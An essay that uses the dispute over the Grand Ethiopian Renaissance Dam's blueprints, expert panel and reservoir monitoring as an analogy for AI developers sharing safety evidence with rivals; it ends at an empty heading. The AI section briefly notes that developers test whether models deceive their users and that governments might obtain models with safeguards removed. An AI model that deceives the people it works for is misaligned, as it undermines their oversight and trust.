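# Sharing design documents without verification: Ethiopia's dam blueprints, Egypt, and AI safety evidence shown to rivals

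## What is being compared, and why?

The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam is a hydroelectric dam on the Blue Nile in western Ethiopia, near the Sudanese border. Ethiopia began building it in April 2011 and inaugurated it on 9 September 2025. Egypt, which lies downstream and has little other fresh water, objected from the beginning. In May 2011 Ethiopia reportedly agreed to let Egyptian experts examine the blueprints, and a panel with Egyptian members later reviewed the design. But the two countries have never agreed on a way for Egypt to check how Ethiopia fills and runs the dam.

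Should a wary rival be reassured by seeing another party's plans if it is given no way to check what happens afterwards? This question now also arises in artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish documents about the dangers they tested for and the safeguards they added. Competing companies and foreign governments can read those documents but have far less opportunity to see what the developers do next.

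### The river and the dam

Egypt relies on the Nile for about 90 per cent of its fresh water, and about 84 per cent of the river's flow begins in Ethiopia, according to International Crisis Group's *Bridging the Gap in the Nile Waters Dispute* (2019). Most of that Ethiopian water comes down the Blue Nile. It carries an average of about 49 billion cubic metres (bcm), or 49 cubic kilometres, a year to the dam site, which is nearly three-fifths of the Nile's total flow.

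The dam is 145 metres high and about 1.8 kilometres long. Its thirteen turbines have a combined capacity of 5,150 megawatts, which makes it the largest hydroelectric plant in Africa. Its reservoir holds 74 billion cubic metres, or roughly a year and a half of the Blue Nile's flow at the dam.

Ethiopia built the dam to generate electricity, which doesn't use up water the way a cotton field does. The water turns the turbines and flows on to Sudan, except for what evaporates from the reservoir or seeps into the ground. So Egypt's worry is largely about timing. Ethiopia had to hold water back to fill the reservoir, and it could do so again in a run of dry years, when Egypt would need the water most.

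Ethiopia and Egypt also disagree about who has a right to the river. In 1929 Britain, which then ruled Sudan and much of East Africa, promised Egypt a veto over irrigation and power works in those territories that would harm Egypt's interests by reducing the water that reached it, delaying its arrival or lowering its level. In 1959 Egypt and newly independent Sudan divided the river, with 55.5 bcm a year for Egypt and 18.5 bcm for Sudan. Ethiopia was a party to neither agreement and received no share, and International Crisis Group noted that it has never recognised either of them. In November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights* (2026), Egypt and Sudan were again citing historical agreements, including the 1959 one, against Ethiopia's independent management of the dam.

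The upstream countries had tried to replace this arrangement. In May 2010 Ethiopia, Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania signed the Cooperative Framework Agreement, a treaty meant for the whole Nile basin, and Egypt rejected it. In *Tension Between Ethiopia and Egypt Over New Dam in the Nile*, the researcher Debay Tadesse called Article 14(b) the most controversial provision. In the upstream countries' version, each state agrees not to "significantly affect" the water security of other states in the basin. Egypt and Sudan wanted the article to protect those states' "current uses and rights" as well. Egypt counts its 1959 share among its rights, so this addition would have written the old division of the river into the new treaty.

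The agreement took effect on 13 October 2024, according to the United Nations Environment Programme. ABC News' *Nile basin nations say water-sharing accord has come into force* reported that Egypt and Sudan had declined to sign. By Tadesse's summary, the treaty obliges its members to regularly exchange readily available data on existing works and on the state of the river. Because Egypt didn't join, it can't claim such data about the dam under the treaty.

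Ethiopia's own conduct gave Egypt reason to be wary. Its government had planned the dam since about 2006 under the name "Project X", in what International Crisis Group described as extreme secrecy. It announced the project on 30 March 2011 and laid the foundation stone three days later. When Ethiopia offered the blueprints in May, Egypt's government had only just learned of the dam and could no longer influence the decision to build it.

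### Plans, rules and records

There are several things Egypt might want to know about the dam, and an answer to one is not an answer to the others.

*Design documents* are the drawings, engineering reports and impact studies that describe how the builders intend something to be made and to behave. *Operating rules* are commitments about how the owner will run it once it is finished, such as how much water Ethiopia will release in a drought. *Operating data* are records of what the owner did, such as the volume of water released each day.

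Ethiopia's dam has two outlets low in the structure, at 542 metres above sea level, that can send water downstream when the reservoir is too low for most of the turbines. An engineer with the drawings can find those outlets and calculate how much water they would pass. The drawings don't show when Ethiopia will open them, which depends on an operating rule. To check whether Ethiopia did open them in a dry March, Egypt would need the release records.

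The filling of the reservoir makes the same point on a larger scale. Ethiopia at first proposed to fill it in three years, while Egypt suggested a process lasting up to fifteen, according to International Crisis Group. If one spreads the filling evenly and ignores evaporation and seepage, three years means holding back about 25 bcm a year, or half of what the Blue Nile brings to the site. Fifteen years means holding back about 5 bcm a year, or a tenth. Those are very different prospects for an Egyptian farmer, and yet both schedules fit the same wall, the same turbines and the same set of drawings. (Ethiopia in the end filled the reservoir over five rainy seasons, from 2020 to 2024.)

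In the *Agreement on Declaration of Principles* (2015), the leaders of Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan promised to agree on rules for the first filling and yearly operation of the dam, but left the content for later. The yearly rules would be ones "which the owner of the dam may adjust from time to time", so Ethiopia could change them. The three countries also promised one another data, but only the data needed for a set of joint studies. Even on paper, Egypt had no general right to the continuing release records that would show whether Ethiopia was following the rules.

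*Disclosure* means giving another party information that the discloser has chosen and prepared. Ethiopia disclosed documents to the expert panel selectively. According to the Middle East Institute, it did not supply seven of the twenty documents the panel requested and made two available only temporarily.

*Verification* means checking a claim by means that the party making the claim does not control. The phrase "without verification" is only partly accurate here, because the panel's members read documents and also visited the construction site four times. Ethiopia's foreign ministry gave that figure in a bulletin reprinted by Horn Affairs (2013). International Rivers, which wanted construction halted and had a leaked copy of the panel's report, gave the same figure in its *GERD Panel of Experts Report*. The two accounts agree on little else, so the number is probably right. Ethiopia controlled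 access to the site, which makes the visits a weak form of verification. But two of the ten experts were Egyptian and four came from outside the region, and Ethiopia could not dictate what they concluded from what they saw.

The panel finished its work in May 2013, though, seven years before Ethiopia began filling the reservoir in July 2020. The experts therefore verified something about the dam's construction but nothing about its operation, including how much water it would release in a drought. International Rivers remarked at the time that the panel seemed to have no continuing role even in the remaining construction.

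Checking how Ethiopia operated the dam would have required *monitoring*, which is verification that continues while the thing is in use. For example, an Egyptian or neutral engineer could read the gauges at the dam every day and report the releases to Cairo. Egypt has no agreement that provides for this. On 2 November 2026, according to allAfrica, Egypt and Sudan were still complaining that Ethiopia ran the dam without any binding agreement.

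Egypt has had such arrangements elsewhere on the Nile. The Sennar Dam is in Sudan, further down the Blue Nile. The 1929 notes, published in the UK Treaty Series (1929), allowed Egyptian officials to measure the dam's discharges with its resident engineer, so that Egypt could check that the dam was being run as agreed.

Egypt got still more at Owen Falls in Uganda, on the river's other main branch. The UK Treaty Series' *Exchanges of Notes regarding the construction of the Owen Falls Dam, Uganda* (1955) contains the terms Britain and Egypt settled between 1949 and 1950. Egypt's public works ministry approved the plans jointly with the Ugandan authorities. An Egyptian engineer and his staff were to live at the site during construction and stay on afterwards. Uganda would send Egypt its measurements of the lakes and rivers, and the Egyptian engineer could inspect the measuring posts to check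 that staff there kept proper records. Egypt paid £E4,200 a year towards the cost.

At Owen Falls, Egypt had the plans, the records and a way of checking the records. The Ugandan electricity board also had to regulate the flow through the dam on the Egyptian engineer's instructions, so Egypt could do more than monitor. That makes Owen Falls a poor model for what Ethiopia ought to have offered. Britain negotiated the deal on behalf of a territory it ruled, and Ethiopia, which regards developing the Blue Nile as its sovereign right, would hardly let a foreign official direct its gates. Sennar is the more useful precedent for the Blue Nile, since Egypt's officials there could measure the water without giving orders about it.

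### AI developers and their rivals

A *frontier AI developer* is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models are computer programs that have learned from enormous quantities of text and other data to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Their behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, so developers have to find out largely by testing what a model can do and how it behaves. They need to know, for example, whether it would help someone break into a hospital's network or grow a dangerous virus, and whether it deceives the people it works for. If the answers are worrying, the developer adds safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests about making weapons.

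*Safety evidence* is the material a developer offers to support a claim that a model is acceptably safe, such as test results, risk analyses and descriptions of safeguards. Developers publish much of this evidence in a *system card*, a report released with a model that describes its abilities, testing and safeguards. They may also show safety evidence privately, for instance to a government.

A system card is disclosure in the sense used for the dam, because the developer decides what goes into it and writes it, though outsiders may contribute some of the testing. Most of its content corresponds to Ethiopia's design documents. The dam's operating rules would correspond to the developer's commitments about who may use the model, which safeguards will stay on, and what discovery would lead it to withdraw the model. The dam's operating data would correspond to logs of how people used the model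 and records of what went wrong.

A system card is better evidence than a blueprint in one respect, because its test results measure a model that already exists, whereas Ethiopia's blueprints described a dam that it had barely begun. But an engineer can calculate from good drawings whether a wall is likely to slide, while nobody can yet calculate from a description of a model how it will behave in a situation that the developer didn't test.

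The word "rival" also covers two different kinds of reader. One is a competing company, which wants to know whether the developer is cutting corners. A company that spends three months on careful testing may lose customers to a developer that spends two weeks, and it will find it easier to stay careful if it can believe that the developer is careful too. It would also like to learn how the developer's model works, which is one reason developers withhold information.

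A competing government cares less about customers. It wants to know whether the model could harm it, by breaking into its power grid or helping a hostile army, and whether the developer's home government can get a version with the safeguards removed. Even a well-tested filter that stops the public from using the model to hack does very little to reassure that government on the last point.

Egypt's position is closer to the government's than Sudan's is. Sudan, just downstream of the dam, has the most to fear from a collapse, and good design documents do address that fear. Egypt mainly fears that the dam will work perfectly and Ethiopia will run it in Ethiopia's interest, which better engineering would not prevent.

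The dam dispute is an analogy for sharing AI safety evidence, not a legal precedent. Agreements between Egypt and Ethiopia don't bind AI companies, and events on the Blue Nile can't prove how OpenAI or the Chinese government will react to a system card. A dam also stays in place, while a developer can copy or alter a model in an afternoon, and Egypt isn't racing Ethiopia to build a bigger dam the way AI developers race to build better models. The case is useful mainly because it has run for so long. System cards are only a few years old, so it is too early to judge how they affect trust between rivals. Ethiopia offered to share its design documents in 2011, and Egypt's response, both before and after the reservoir began to fill, is now on record.

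## What did Ethiopia offer in 2011, and what did Egypt get to see?

Within weeks of the ceremony at the dam site, Egypt's irrigation minister, Hussein al-Atfy, requested the technical and environmental studies so that Egypt could look for any harm to its share of the Nile. Tadesse reported that he also threatened to turn to international pressure, or even consider military action, if Ethiopia didn't reply. By 22 April 2011 the ministry sounded friendlier. A spokesperson said that Egypt had officially asked Ethiopia for all information about the dam and hoped for new relations "based on transparency", according to Ahram Online's *Egypt looks to build closer ties with Ethiopia* (2011).

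Ethiopia's water minister refused to let Egyptians visit the site, and its foreign minister, Hailemariam Desalegn, tied any examination of the dam to the Cooperative Framework Agreement, the basin treaty that Egypt had rejected the year before. Daily News Egypt's *Egypt tells Ethiopia it will negotiate over Nile* quotes him as saying that Ethiopia was "an independent country". He said the treaty already gave all countries the option of an examination, so Egypt should come to an agreement under which they could work as equals.

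Hailemariam had a point about the treaty's text, which by Tadesse's summary has members exchange information on planned works through a Nile River Basin Commission. But that commission didn't exist in 2011, because the treaty wouldn't take effect for another thirteen years. Egypt would have had to give up its claim to a veto over upstream dams in return for information that no institution was yet responsible for passing on. Ethiopia could also have sent Egypt a set of drawings without a treaty.

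Egypt would not accept a link between the treaty and the dam's technical files. On 1 May a government source told the State Information Service, whose reports Horn Affairs (2011) reprinted, that the two were separate matters and that Egypt would not approve the dam until it had the designs. The source said Egypt had so far received only "oral messages" through the media.

### The blueprint offer

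Egypt's prime minister, Essam Sharaf, visited Ethiopia later that month. The claim that Ethiopia then opened its blueprints comes from a short Egypt Independent article, *Egypt approves of Ethiopia’s Renaissance Dam in principle*, which relies on one unnamed official. According to this official, Sharaf and Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, had agreed that an Egyptian technical committee would examine the blueprints to see whether the dam would reduce Egypt's quota of Nile water. Egypt might also help build the dam.

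That is thin sourcing for such a large change of policy. The article contains no date for the examination, and nothing about whether the committee could take copies home or what would happen if it found harm. The headline is also odd, because Egypt had apparently approved the dam "in principle" before seeing the designs, though two weeks earlier it had said it would approve nothing until it saw them. Either the government had changed its position considerably in two weeks, or the official was describing a friendly visit as favourably as possible.

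Ethiopia probably never handed blueprints directly to Egypt. In May 2020 both governments sent the United Nations Security Council their own histories of the dispute, and neither mentions such a handover. Egypt's history is in *Letter dated 1 May 2020 from the Permanent Representative of Egypt* (Edrees, 2020), and Ethiopia's is in its reply, *Letter dated 14 May 2020 from the Permanent Representative of Ethiopia* (Amde, 2020). Ethiopia's omission is the stronger evidence because its letter lists its acts of good faith, including its acceptance of a subcontractor that Egypt had picked for a later study. If an Egyptian committee had gone through the blueprints in 2011, Ethiopia would have had every reason to mention it.

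The offer may instead have turned into the expert panel. Daniel Berhane, a supporter of the dam, wrote in Horn Affairs that Ethiopia proposed a panel a month after the project's launch, which is early May 2011. That is close to the date of Sharaf's visit, so the "Egyptian technical committee" and the later panel could have been the same idea, which an Egyptian official described in the terms that would be best received in Cairo.

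The leaders announced the panel on 17 September 2011, when Meles visited Cairo. Meles said they had agreed "to quickly establish a tripartite team of technical experts", according to an Al Jazeera report reprinted by Mideast Environment. Sharaf said that the dam "could be a source of benefit". By then Ethiopia had dropped its condition from April. Egypt still hadn't signed the treaty, and Meles said that Ethiopia was delaying its own ratification so that "the new Egypt" could study the text.

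Egypt gave something up too. Under the reported May arrangement, its engineers would have examined the plans and drawn their own conclusions about Egypt's quota. In the new team, they would share the work with Ethiopians and Sudanese, and any finding would need the others' agreement. But Ethiopia would find it much harder to dismiss a finding its own experts had signed.

### The expert panel

The three water ministers settled the panel's terms of reference on 29 November 2011, according to *Report on Renaissance Dam notes concerns for Egypt, Sudan* (Aman, 2014). Aman, a journalist in Cairo, had obtained a hard copy of the panel's final report. Each country would name two experts. The four experts from other countries were German, South African, French and British, according to Amde's letter.

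The panel's mandate was partly technical and partly diplomatic. In the version that the Ethiopian Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in June 2013, the experts were to review the design documents, share information openly, help each country understand the dam's costs and benefits, and look for harm to Egypt and Sudan. They were also to build confidence between Ethiopia and its downstream neighbours. The ministers described the panel's role as "mainly facilitative". Ethiopia's National Panel of Experts, a separate body that advised on the dam, quoted that phrase in its 2014 statement *International River Network (IRN)* to rebut the idea that the ten experts had been overseers. The national panel was right about this, because the ten could recommend changes but had no power to delay construction, which the foreign ministry said was "independent of the activities of the Panel".

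The panel didn't hold its first meeting until May 2012, thirteen months after Egypt's request. Berhane blamed Egypt, which he said had dragged out the choice of experts. In the letter to the Security Council, Egypt accused Ethiopia of obstruction in every round of talks, but said nothing specific about these months. Part of the delay can be explained without blaming either side, since the ministers took until the end of November to agree the terms, and three governments then had to accept the same four outsiders. Egypt had no obvious reason to stall while Ethiopia kept building, unless Egypt feared that sending experts would look like consent to the dam. The two governments also differ on whose idea the panel was, though their accounts could both be true. Ethiopia says that it took the initiative, while Egypt says that Ethiopia agreed to a panel "following protests by Egypt".

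The panel worked for a year, holding six meetings and visiting the site four times. A group of geotechnical experts, who study how rock and soil behave under a structure, joined later. The panel delivered its report on 31 May 2013. Aman wrote that all ten members signed each of its 48 pages. With the annexes, the report ran to more than 800 pages.

### Which documents did the panel see?

Two weeks after the panel finished, the Ethiopian foreign ministry said the experts had reached their conclusions "after seeing all the documentation" for the design, the construction and the related studies. But International Rivers, which had a leaked copy of the report, said Ethiopia had not shared the analyses of the project's costs and benefits or the key geotechnical assessments for the main dam and the saddle dam (a second, lower barrier that closes a gap in the reservoir's rim).

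Aman, working from her own copy, also found that Ethiopia had not provided the feasibility and cost studies. She counted 153 studies that it did submit, which fits the figure of "more than 150" that Ethiopia gave the Security Council. The accounts differ so much partly because the panel received many studies but still lacked some key reports.

When Ethiopia's national experts replied to International Rivers in April 2014, they did not deny that Ethiopia had withheld documents. Their long statement instead accused the group of working for "Egyptian paymasters" and defended the dam's benefits. International Rivers answered in *No Room for Debate on Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam?* that the statement had not dealt with the panel's concerns at all. It also pointed out that two of the panel's ten members sat on the national body. Those two knew exactly which documents the panel had received.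 Berhane, who went through International Rivers' summary almost line by line, did not address the withheld documents either.

The ministry's "all" was almost certainly wrong about the cost studies, since two separate readers of the panel's report agree on this. The claim about the geotechnical assessments is probably right too, but has weaker support. The panel asked for someone to verify the dam's stability against "additional geological and geotechnical findings". That could mean that Ethiopia had the findings and withheld them, or only that its designers had not yet included them in their calculations.

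The cost-benefit analyses bore on one of Egypt's main suspicions, which concerned the reservoir's size. Edrees's letter cites a 2007 study for a smaller dam at the same place, which put the best reservoir size at 14.47 bcm. Ethiopia was building one of 74 bcm, and Egypt said the increase raised questions about the dam's "actual purpose". Ethiopia replied that it had chosen the size through a study of its energy needs and the river's flow, and that the panel had found the size "consistent with the inflow" at the site. That finding shows that the river can supply a reservoir that large, but to learn why Ethiopia wanted one, Egypt would have had to see what each extra bcm was expected to earn.

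### What the panel found

Much of what the panel read was out of date. The contractor had written the main design report, a preliminary document, about two and a half years earlier and had since made essential changes to the design. The basic design criteria dated from December 2010 and did not cover the conditions at the site. International Rivers put these criticisms at the top of its summary.

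Berhane accused International Rivers of cherry-picking, and the longer extracts he printed partly support him. The panel had called the general criteria acceptable as an early guideline and had praised their use of international standards. It wanted an update because construction was under way and most site investigations were complete. Berhane also accused the group of misquoting the panel when it called the main report outdated, but his own extract contains the words "the present report is outdated".

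In May 2011, Ethiopia had much less to disclose than the word "blueprints" suggests. An Egyptian committee reviewing the plans then would have read these same early documents. The calculations of whether the wall would stand, which the panel did review, came later, in versions dated July 2012 and March 2013. Ethiopia had hired one contractor to design, supply and build the dam, and under that kind of contract the detailed drawings follow the work instead of preceding it.

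The panel's main safety concern was sliding. A concrete dam of this type holds back water mainly by its weight, which presses it against the rock below. Natural cracks, called joints, run through that rock, and a block of it could slip along a joint and carry the dam with it. Engineers therefore need to know how much sideways force a joint can resist. A joint's *peak shear strength* is the most it can resist before it first slips, and its *residual shear strength* is the smaller resistance that remains after its two faces have moved and worn. In an invented example, if a joint's friction angle falls from 45 degrees to 30, its frictional resistance falls by about two-fifths.

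The panel said the designers should use the residual value for the long term. It accepted their method in principle for that early stage of design but called their strength figures "too optimistic", and it warned that the foundation might need extra structural work to prevent sliding. Berhane objected that "shear strength" referred to the ground, not the dam. He was right, but a dam also fails if it slides along with its foundation. He made a stronger point by quoting the panel's praise for the updated stability report as "well prepared and detailed", which International Rivers had left out.

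Also, no one could have known everything at the time. Engineers at the site later told Horn Affairs that they resolved the unknowns only after they diverted the river and could study its bed. Ethiopia held the diversion ceremony on 28 May 2013, three days before the panel submitted its report.

The panel was harshest about the study of how the dam would affect the river. It called the analysis "very basic" and said it lacked the detail, sophistication and reliability that such a large project required. The designers had given no details of the computer model they used. The panel could not reconcile their figures for the water passing between Ethiopia's dam and the High Aswan Dam in southern Egypt, whose reservoir Egypt draws on in dry years. The designers had not estimated how much water would seep deep into the ground while the new reservoir filled, or tested how climate change might alter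 the flow. The panel thought their estimate of evaporation was about the right size, though not conclusive.

Even that basic study contained a warning for Egypt. Patrick Kingsley described two cases in The Guardian's *Nile dam study fails to stem the tide of Egyptian indignation* (2014). If Ethiopia filled the reservoir in years of average or good rain, the power capacity of the High Aswan Dam might temporarily fall by 6 per cent. If it filled the reservoir in dry years, the Ethiopian dam could "significantly impact on water supply to Egypt" and cut the power from Aswan for long periods. Aman, reading the same pages, reported that the water level behind Aswan would be lower for at least four years.

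The assessment of environmental and social effects covered only the area upstream of the dam, inside Ethiopia. The panel said that its form met the standards of most international lenders, but that it did not treat the downstream effects as significant. The panel recommended two new joint studies by the three countries, a detailed computer model of the whole Eastern Nile and a full assessment of the effects across borders. Ethiopia's defenders had a reasonable answer, which suggests that a rival demanding an analysis of the harm to itself may have to disclose something too. Berhane wrote that Ethiopia could not study the dam's effects inside Egypt without Egypt's cooperation, and the national experts said that their own desk study needed data from the downstream countries.

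Last, the panel learned very little about how Ethiopia would run the dam. Aman wrote that the plans contained no model of its operation and no figures for the flow that would reach the downstream countries, and that the panel therefore could not assess the real effect on them. The panel could not tell whether the design allowed the river's lowest dry-season flows to be released downstream without using the turbines or the spillway. It also wanted a closer look at whether the dam would supply steady power or bursts at peak demand. A dam that runs mainly for the evening peak releases water downstream in pulses. The panel wrote that the effects downstream came from the first filling and the "actual operation strategy", and that the studies had not dealt with these adequately.

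Outside specialists who later read the leaked text took it calmly. David Shinn, a former American ambassador to Ethiopia, found "no shocking surprises" but a number of concerns (Shinn, 2014, *Experts Report on Ethiopia's Grand Renaissance Dam*). Jennifer Veilleux, who was finishing a doctorate on the dam, thought there was little new in it and that the largest gap was the missing survey of local ecosystems (Veilleux, 2014, *Hydroelectric in Laos*, a page of blog posts). Ana Cascão of the Stockholm International Water Institute told the Guardian that the panel had been "quite positive" on safety and even on water for Egypt. She expected the dam to even out the river's flow over the year and to trap silt that would otherwise settle behind Aswan.

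### Ten months of secrecy

For ten months, readers outside the three governments could not make any such judgement. The governments received the panel's report in confidence. It was to stay private until they reached agreement (Yahia, 2013, *Leaked report sparks disagreement between Egypt and Ethiopia over dam*), but both Egypt and Ethiopia started releasing selected details almost at once.

On 3 June 2013, Ethiopia's foreign ministry spokesman, Dina Mufti, said that the panel's findings would largely end the dispute and that any remaining objection would be "prejudice" (Tekle 2013, *Ethiopia says Panel findings on Nile dam will end water dispute*). Sudan welcomed the findings. The Egyptian presidency replied that Ethiopia's studies were inadequate for a project of this scale and that the panel had asked for more. On 14 June, the Ethiopian foreign ministry went further, claiming that the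 panel had not mentioned any adverse effect on Egypt, Sudan or Ethiopia.

That claim was false. The passage on filling the reservoir in dry years describes such an effect, and Shinn could cite page 41, where the panel set out the main harms and benefits for Egypt. But in June 2013, a reader in Khartoum or London had only the conflicting statements of the ministry and the Egyptian presidency.

Egypt's side also went beyond what the panel had found. On 20 June, Daily News Egypt's *Ethiopia unveils IPoE report* (2013) reported both an Ethiopian announcement that the dam posed no risk and remarks by Ala al-Zawahiri, whom the Egyptian press identified as a member of the panel. He said the dam would cut Egypt's share of the Nile by 15 bcm, or about 27 per cent. The panel had produced no such figure and, according to the Guardian, had not tried to calculate Egypt's exact loss. Seven years later,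 in Edrees's letter, Egypt told the Security Council that the panel had described "the Ethiopian studies" as very basic. The fuller extract in Horn Affairs shows that the panel was describing one study, on hydrology, and had approved of several others.

Egypt seems to have been the country that wanted the text kept secret. The Guardian reported that one of the three governments had blocked publication, and Cascão said it was Egypt. An Egyptian diplomatic source told Aman much the same. Veilleux, however, described all three as keeping the text from the public, and Yahia's account implies that they had all agreed to wait.

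The explanations for Egypt's stance contradict each other. Cascão thought Egypt had fought publication because the findings were too favourable to the dam. Aman's source, a diplomat, said they favoured Egypt, which was saving them as a "pressure card" to make Ethiopia change the dam's specifications. He had an obvious interest in saying so, though he did admit to the secrecy. The text contained points in each side's favour, so both motives are possible. Ethiopia could have released its own design documents without asking Egypt, but it did not.

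In March 2014, International Rivers received a leaked copy of the experts' report, which it published on the 31st. An Ethiopian government spokesman, Getachew Reda, called the group "absolutely biased" and its work part of an Egyptian smear campaign. Berhane complained that only 54 of more than 800 pages had leaked, and that those pages referred constantly to the rest. His complaint was fair, though Ethiopia had helped keep the other pages secret. The leaked pages let anyone compare each government's announcements with what the ten experts had signed. But readers could not check the experts' own work, because the annexes and the design documents Ethiopia had given the experts were still confidential.

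## What could Egypt learn from the documents, and what could it observe for itself?

An engineer who knows a dam's dimensions can work out the limits of what it can do, whatever its owner intends. The leaked report and Ethiopia's announcements supplied most of the dimensions an engineer in Cairo or Khartoum would need.

The amount of water stored matters most. The reservoir holds 74 billion cubic metres (bcm) when the water is 640 metres above sea level. If the dam collapsed when the reservoir was full, most of that water would pour into Sudan. The first Sudanese dam in its path, Roseires, holds about 7.4 bcm, a tenth as much, and could not contain the flood.

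Eleven of the thirteen turbines need a water level of at least 590 metres. Engineers call the 59.2 bcm above that level usable storage and the 14.8 bcm below it dead storage. Egypt can use the usable storage figure to estimate how much water Ethiopia might take out of the river again in later years. If Ethiopia ran the reservoir down to 590 metres during a drought to keep its power stations going, refilling it would take 59.2 bcm, or more than fourteen months of the Blue Nile's average flow. It could take somewhat more, because the other two turbines and the low outlets can draw water from below 590 metres.

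The spillways, which let surplus water past the dam, set the upper limit on releases. The main spillway has six gates and can pass 14,700 cubic metres a second, more than nine times the river's average flow. At that rate the water would fill an empty Roseires reservoir in under six days. The bottom of the main spillway is at about 625 metres, so Ethiopia can use it only when the reservoir is high. With two more spillways that have no gates, the design allows for a flood of 30,200 cubic metres a second, the largest its engineers thought possible. A Sudanese engineer can use these numbers to plan evacuations and decide how much room to leave in Roseires.

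But the limits on the flow are far apart. Ethiopia could cut the river to almost nothing for weeks or send more than a billion cubic metres downstream in a day.

### One dam, many possible rivers

Over any period, the change in a reservoir's stored water equals the inflow minus the release and the losses, which are mainly evaporation and seepage. The design shown in the drawings determines how much the reservoir can store, the weather largely determines the inflow, and Ethiopia chooses the release.

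The Blue Nile brings an average of 48.8 bcm a year to the dam. Without losses, releasing 35 bcm a year would leave 13.8 bcm behind and fill the reservoir in about 5.4 years. Releasing 40 bcm would leave only 8.8 bcm behind, and filling would take about 8.4 years. In late 2019, Ethiopia reportedly proposed releasing 35 bcm a year and filling the reservoir in five years, while Egypt asked for 40 bcm and seven years.

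Both reported periods are shorter than the simple balance gives, and staged filling doesn't explain the difference. Researchers appointed by the three countries met in 2018 and 2019 and drew up a preliminary plan, which *Understanding and managing new risks on the Nile* used for its calculations. Under this plan, Ethiopia would keep 4.9 bcm in the first year, enough to bring the water up to the two lowest turbines, and 13.5 bcm in the second. From the third year it would release at least 35 bcm annually. The remaining 55.6 bcm would take another four average years, making six years in all, which is longer than the simple balance gives.

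A slightly different figure for the river does explain it. Ali, Melsen and Teuling (2023), in *Inferring reservoir filling strategies under limited-data-availability conditions using hydrological modeling*, round the average flow at the dam to about 50 bcm. With that number the balance comes close to what both sides proposed:

| Water released each year | Years to fill if the river brings 48.8 bcm | Years to fill if the river brings 50 bcm | Reported proposal |
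|---|---|---|---|
| 35 bcm | 5.4 | 4.9 | Ethiopia, 5 years |
| 40 bcm | 8.4 | 7.4 | Egypt, 7 years |

So the negotiators may have used a rounder number. The table also shows how sensitive Egypt's plan was to the amount of water available. An extra 1.2 bcm a year, or 2.5 per cent more water, shortens the filling time by a year, because the plan releases most of the river and stores only what is left. Evaporation lengthens the filling time. A full reservoir should lose about 1.5 bcm a year, and if it lost that much from the start, filling at Egypt's preferred rate would take about ten years.

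The choice of how much water to release matters most in a drought. Suppose the river brings only 30 bcm in a year and the reservoir starts half full. With the dam shown in the drawings, Ethiopia could pass on all 30 bcm and keep the reservoir half full. It could also hold back 15 bcm to protect the next year's electricity supply, which would halve the flow to Sudan. Or it could add 10 bcm from the reservoir and send 40 bcm, more than the river would have carried without a dam.

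How much a bad year would hurt Egypt also depends on how full its reservoir is. The High Aswan Dam can store 162 billion cubic metres, more than twice as much as Ethiopia's dam. If the reservoir were nearly full, Egypt could cover a shortfall of 15 billion cubic metres from storage, but after several dry years it might not have enough water to do so.

### A design that kept changing

Even the dam's planned limits changed while Egypt was asking about them. In 2011 Ethiopia planned a reservoir that would hold 66 bcm and cover 1,680 square kilometres. By the time the expert panel reported in 2013, the plan had grown to 74 bcm and 1,874 square kilometres. The extra 8 bcm is about a seventh of the yearly share that Egypt claims under the 1959 agreement. If Egyptian engineers had taken blueprints home in May 2011, they would have been working with a reservoir that was too small.

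The power station's design changed more often. The first plan had fifteen turbines of 350 megawatts each. In 2012 Ethiopia switched to sixteen larger turbines, and in 2017 it raised the rating of fourteen of them, bringing the planned capacity to 6,450 megawatts. In October 2019 a senior Ethiopian official said the station would have thirteen turbines and a capacity of 5,150 megawatts, less than in the original plan.

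Some of these design changes made the dam safer, and there is nothing sinister in them. After the panel raised the danger of extreme floods, the contractor reportedly lengthened the emergency spillway from 300 metres to 1,200. But if a downstream country receives a design once, with no promise of updates, the design it relies on will gradually stop matching the dam being built.

The final design was also a poor guide to how many turbines were running. The first turbine started in February 2022, the second that August and two more in August 2024. When the reservoir reached its full level that autumn, only four of the thirteen turbines had entered service. Water that can't pass through a turbine must leave through an outlet or spillway or stay in the reservoir, so the number of working turbines affected the flow of water into Sudan.

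### Measuring a reservoir from space

Egypt could at least watch the reservoir fill. The American Landsat and European Sentinel satellites photograph the area regularly, and anyone can download their images for free.

To estimate the volume of water from an image, researchers first trace the edge of the lake. Water absorbs near-infrared light but reflects some green light, so a computer program can find the water in an ordinary satellite image by comparing the two. Cloud blocks this method, but radar satellites send out their own signal, which passes through cloud. Smooth water reflects most of that signal away from the satellite, so a lake looks dark. Tazwar, Maathuis and Shakya (2026) combined radar images with height measurements to track the reservoir as it filled. In an earlier thesis, Tazwar compared the radar maps with other satellite images and found accuracies between 97 and 99 per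 cent. If these scores include large areas of obviously dry hillside, they slightly overstate how well the method works, since the shoreline is the difficult part.

The next step requires knowing the shape of the valley under the water. The Space Shuttle mapped this terrain by radar in 2000, when the valley was still dry. Ali and colleagues used that map to calculate the lake's area and volume at each water level. Some satellites also carry altimeters, which measure the water level directly by timing a radar pulse that bounces off the surface.

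The expert panel's leaked report couldn't show how much water Ethiopia was storing, but it helped outsiders measure it more accurately. Ali and colleagues had two competing tables relating the lake's area to its volume, their own and one from the Nile Basin Initiative, an organisation of the river's countries. They checked both against the dimensions in the report and chose their own because it fitted better.

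Engineers concerned with running Roseires tested how accurately satellites could measure the water level in the Ethiopian reservoir. They calculated the level from the river's flow at the border and the size of the dam's openings, then compared it with the satellite readings. After they corrected for consistent errors, the typical error was 1.12 metres for radar images, 0.74 for optical images and 0.37 for an altimeter. Before the correction, the radar readings were off by nearly six metres.

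Small differences in level amount to a lot of water over the full lake, where 0.37 metres is about 0.7 billion cubic metres (bcm) and 1.12 metres is about 2.1 bcm. A newer satellite, SWOT, launched in December 2022, measures both level and extent in all weather. Das and Hossain (2025), in *Multi-Satellite Tracking of Surface Water Storage Change*, found that it measured the levels of reservoirs in general with much smaller errors.

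The filling is also hard to observe as it happens, because Ethiopia fills the reservoir during the rainy season, when clouds cover the highlands. Of the 133 Landsat images that Ali and colleagues collected between January 2020 and September 2022, only 70 were mostly free of cloud, and the gaps fell between June and September. Their first usable measurement after the 2020 filling dates from 19 August, four weeks after Ethiopia announced it had finished. Radar covers some of these gaps, but the Sentinel radar satellites pass over only every six to twelve days.

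### What the river gauges add

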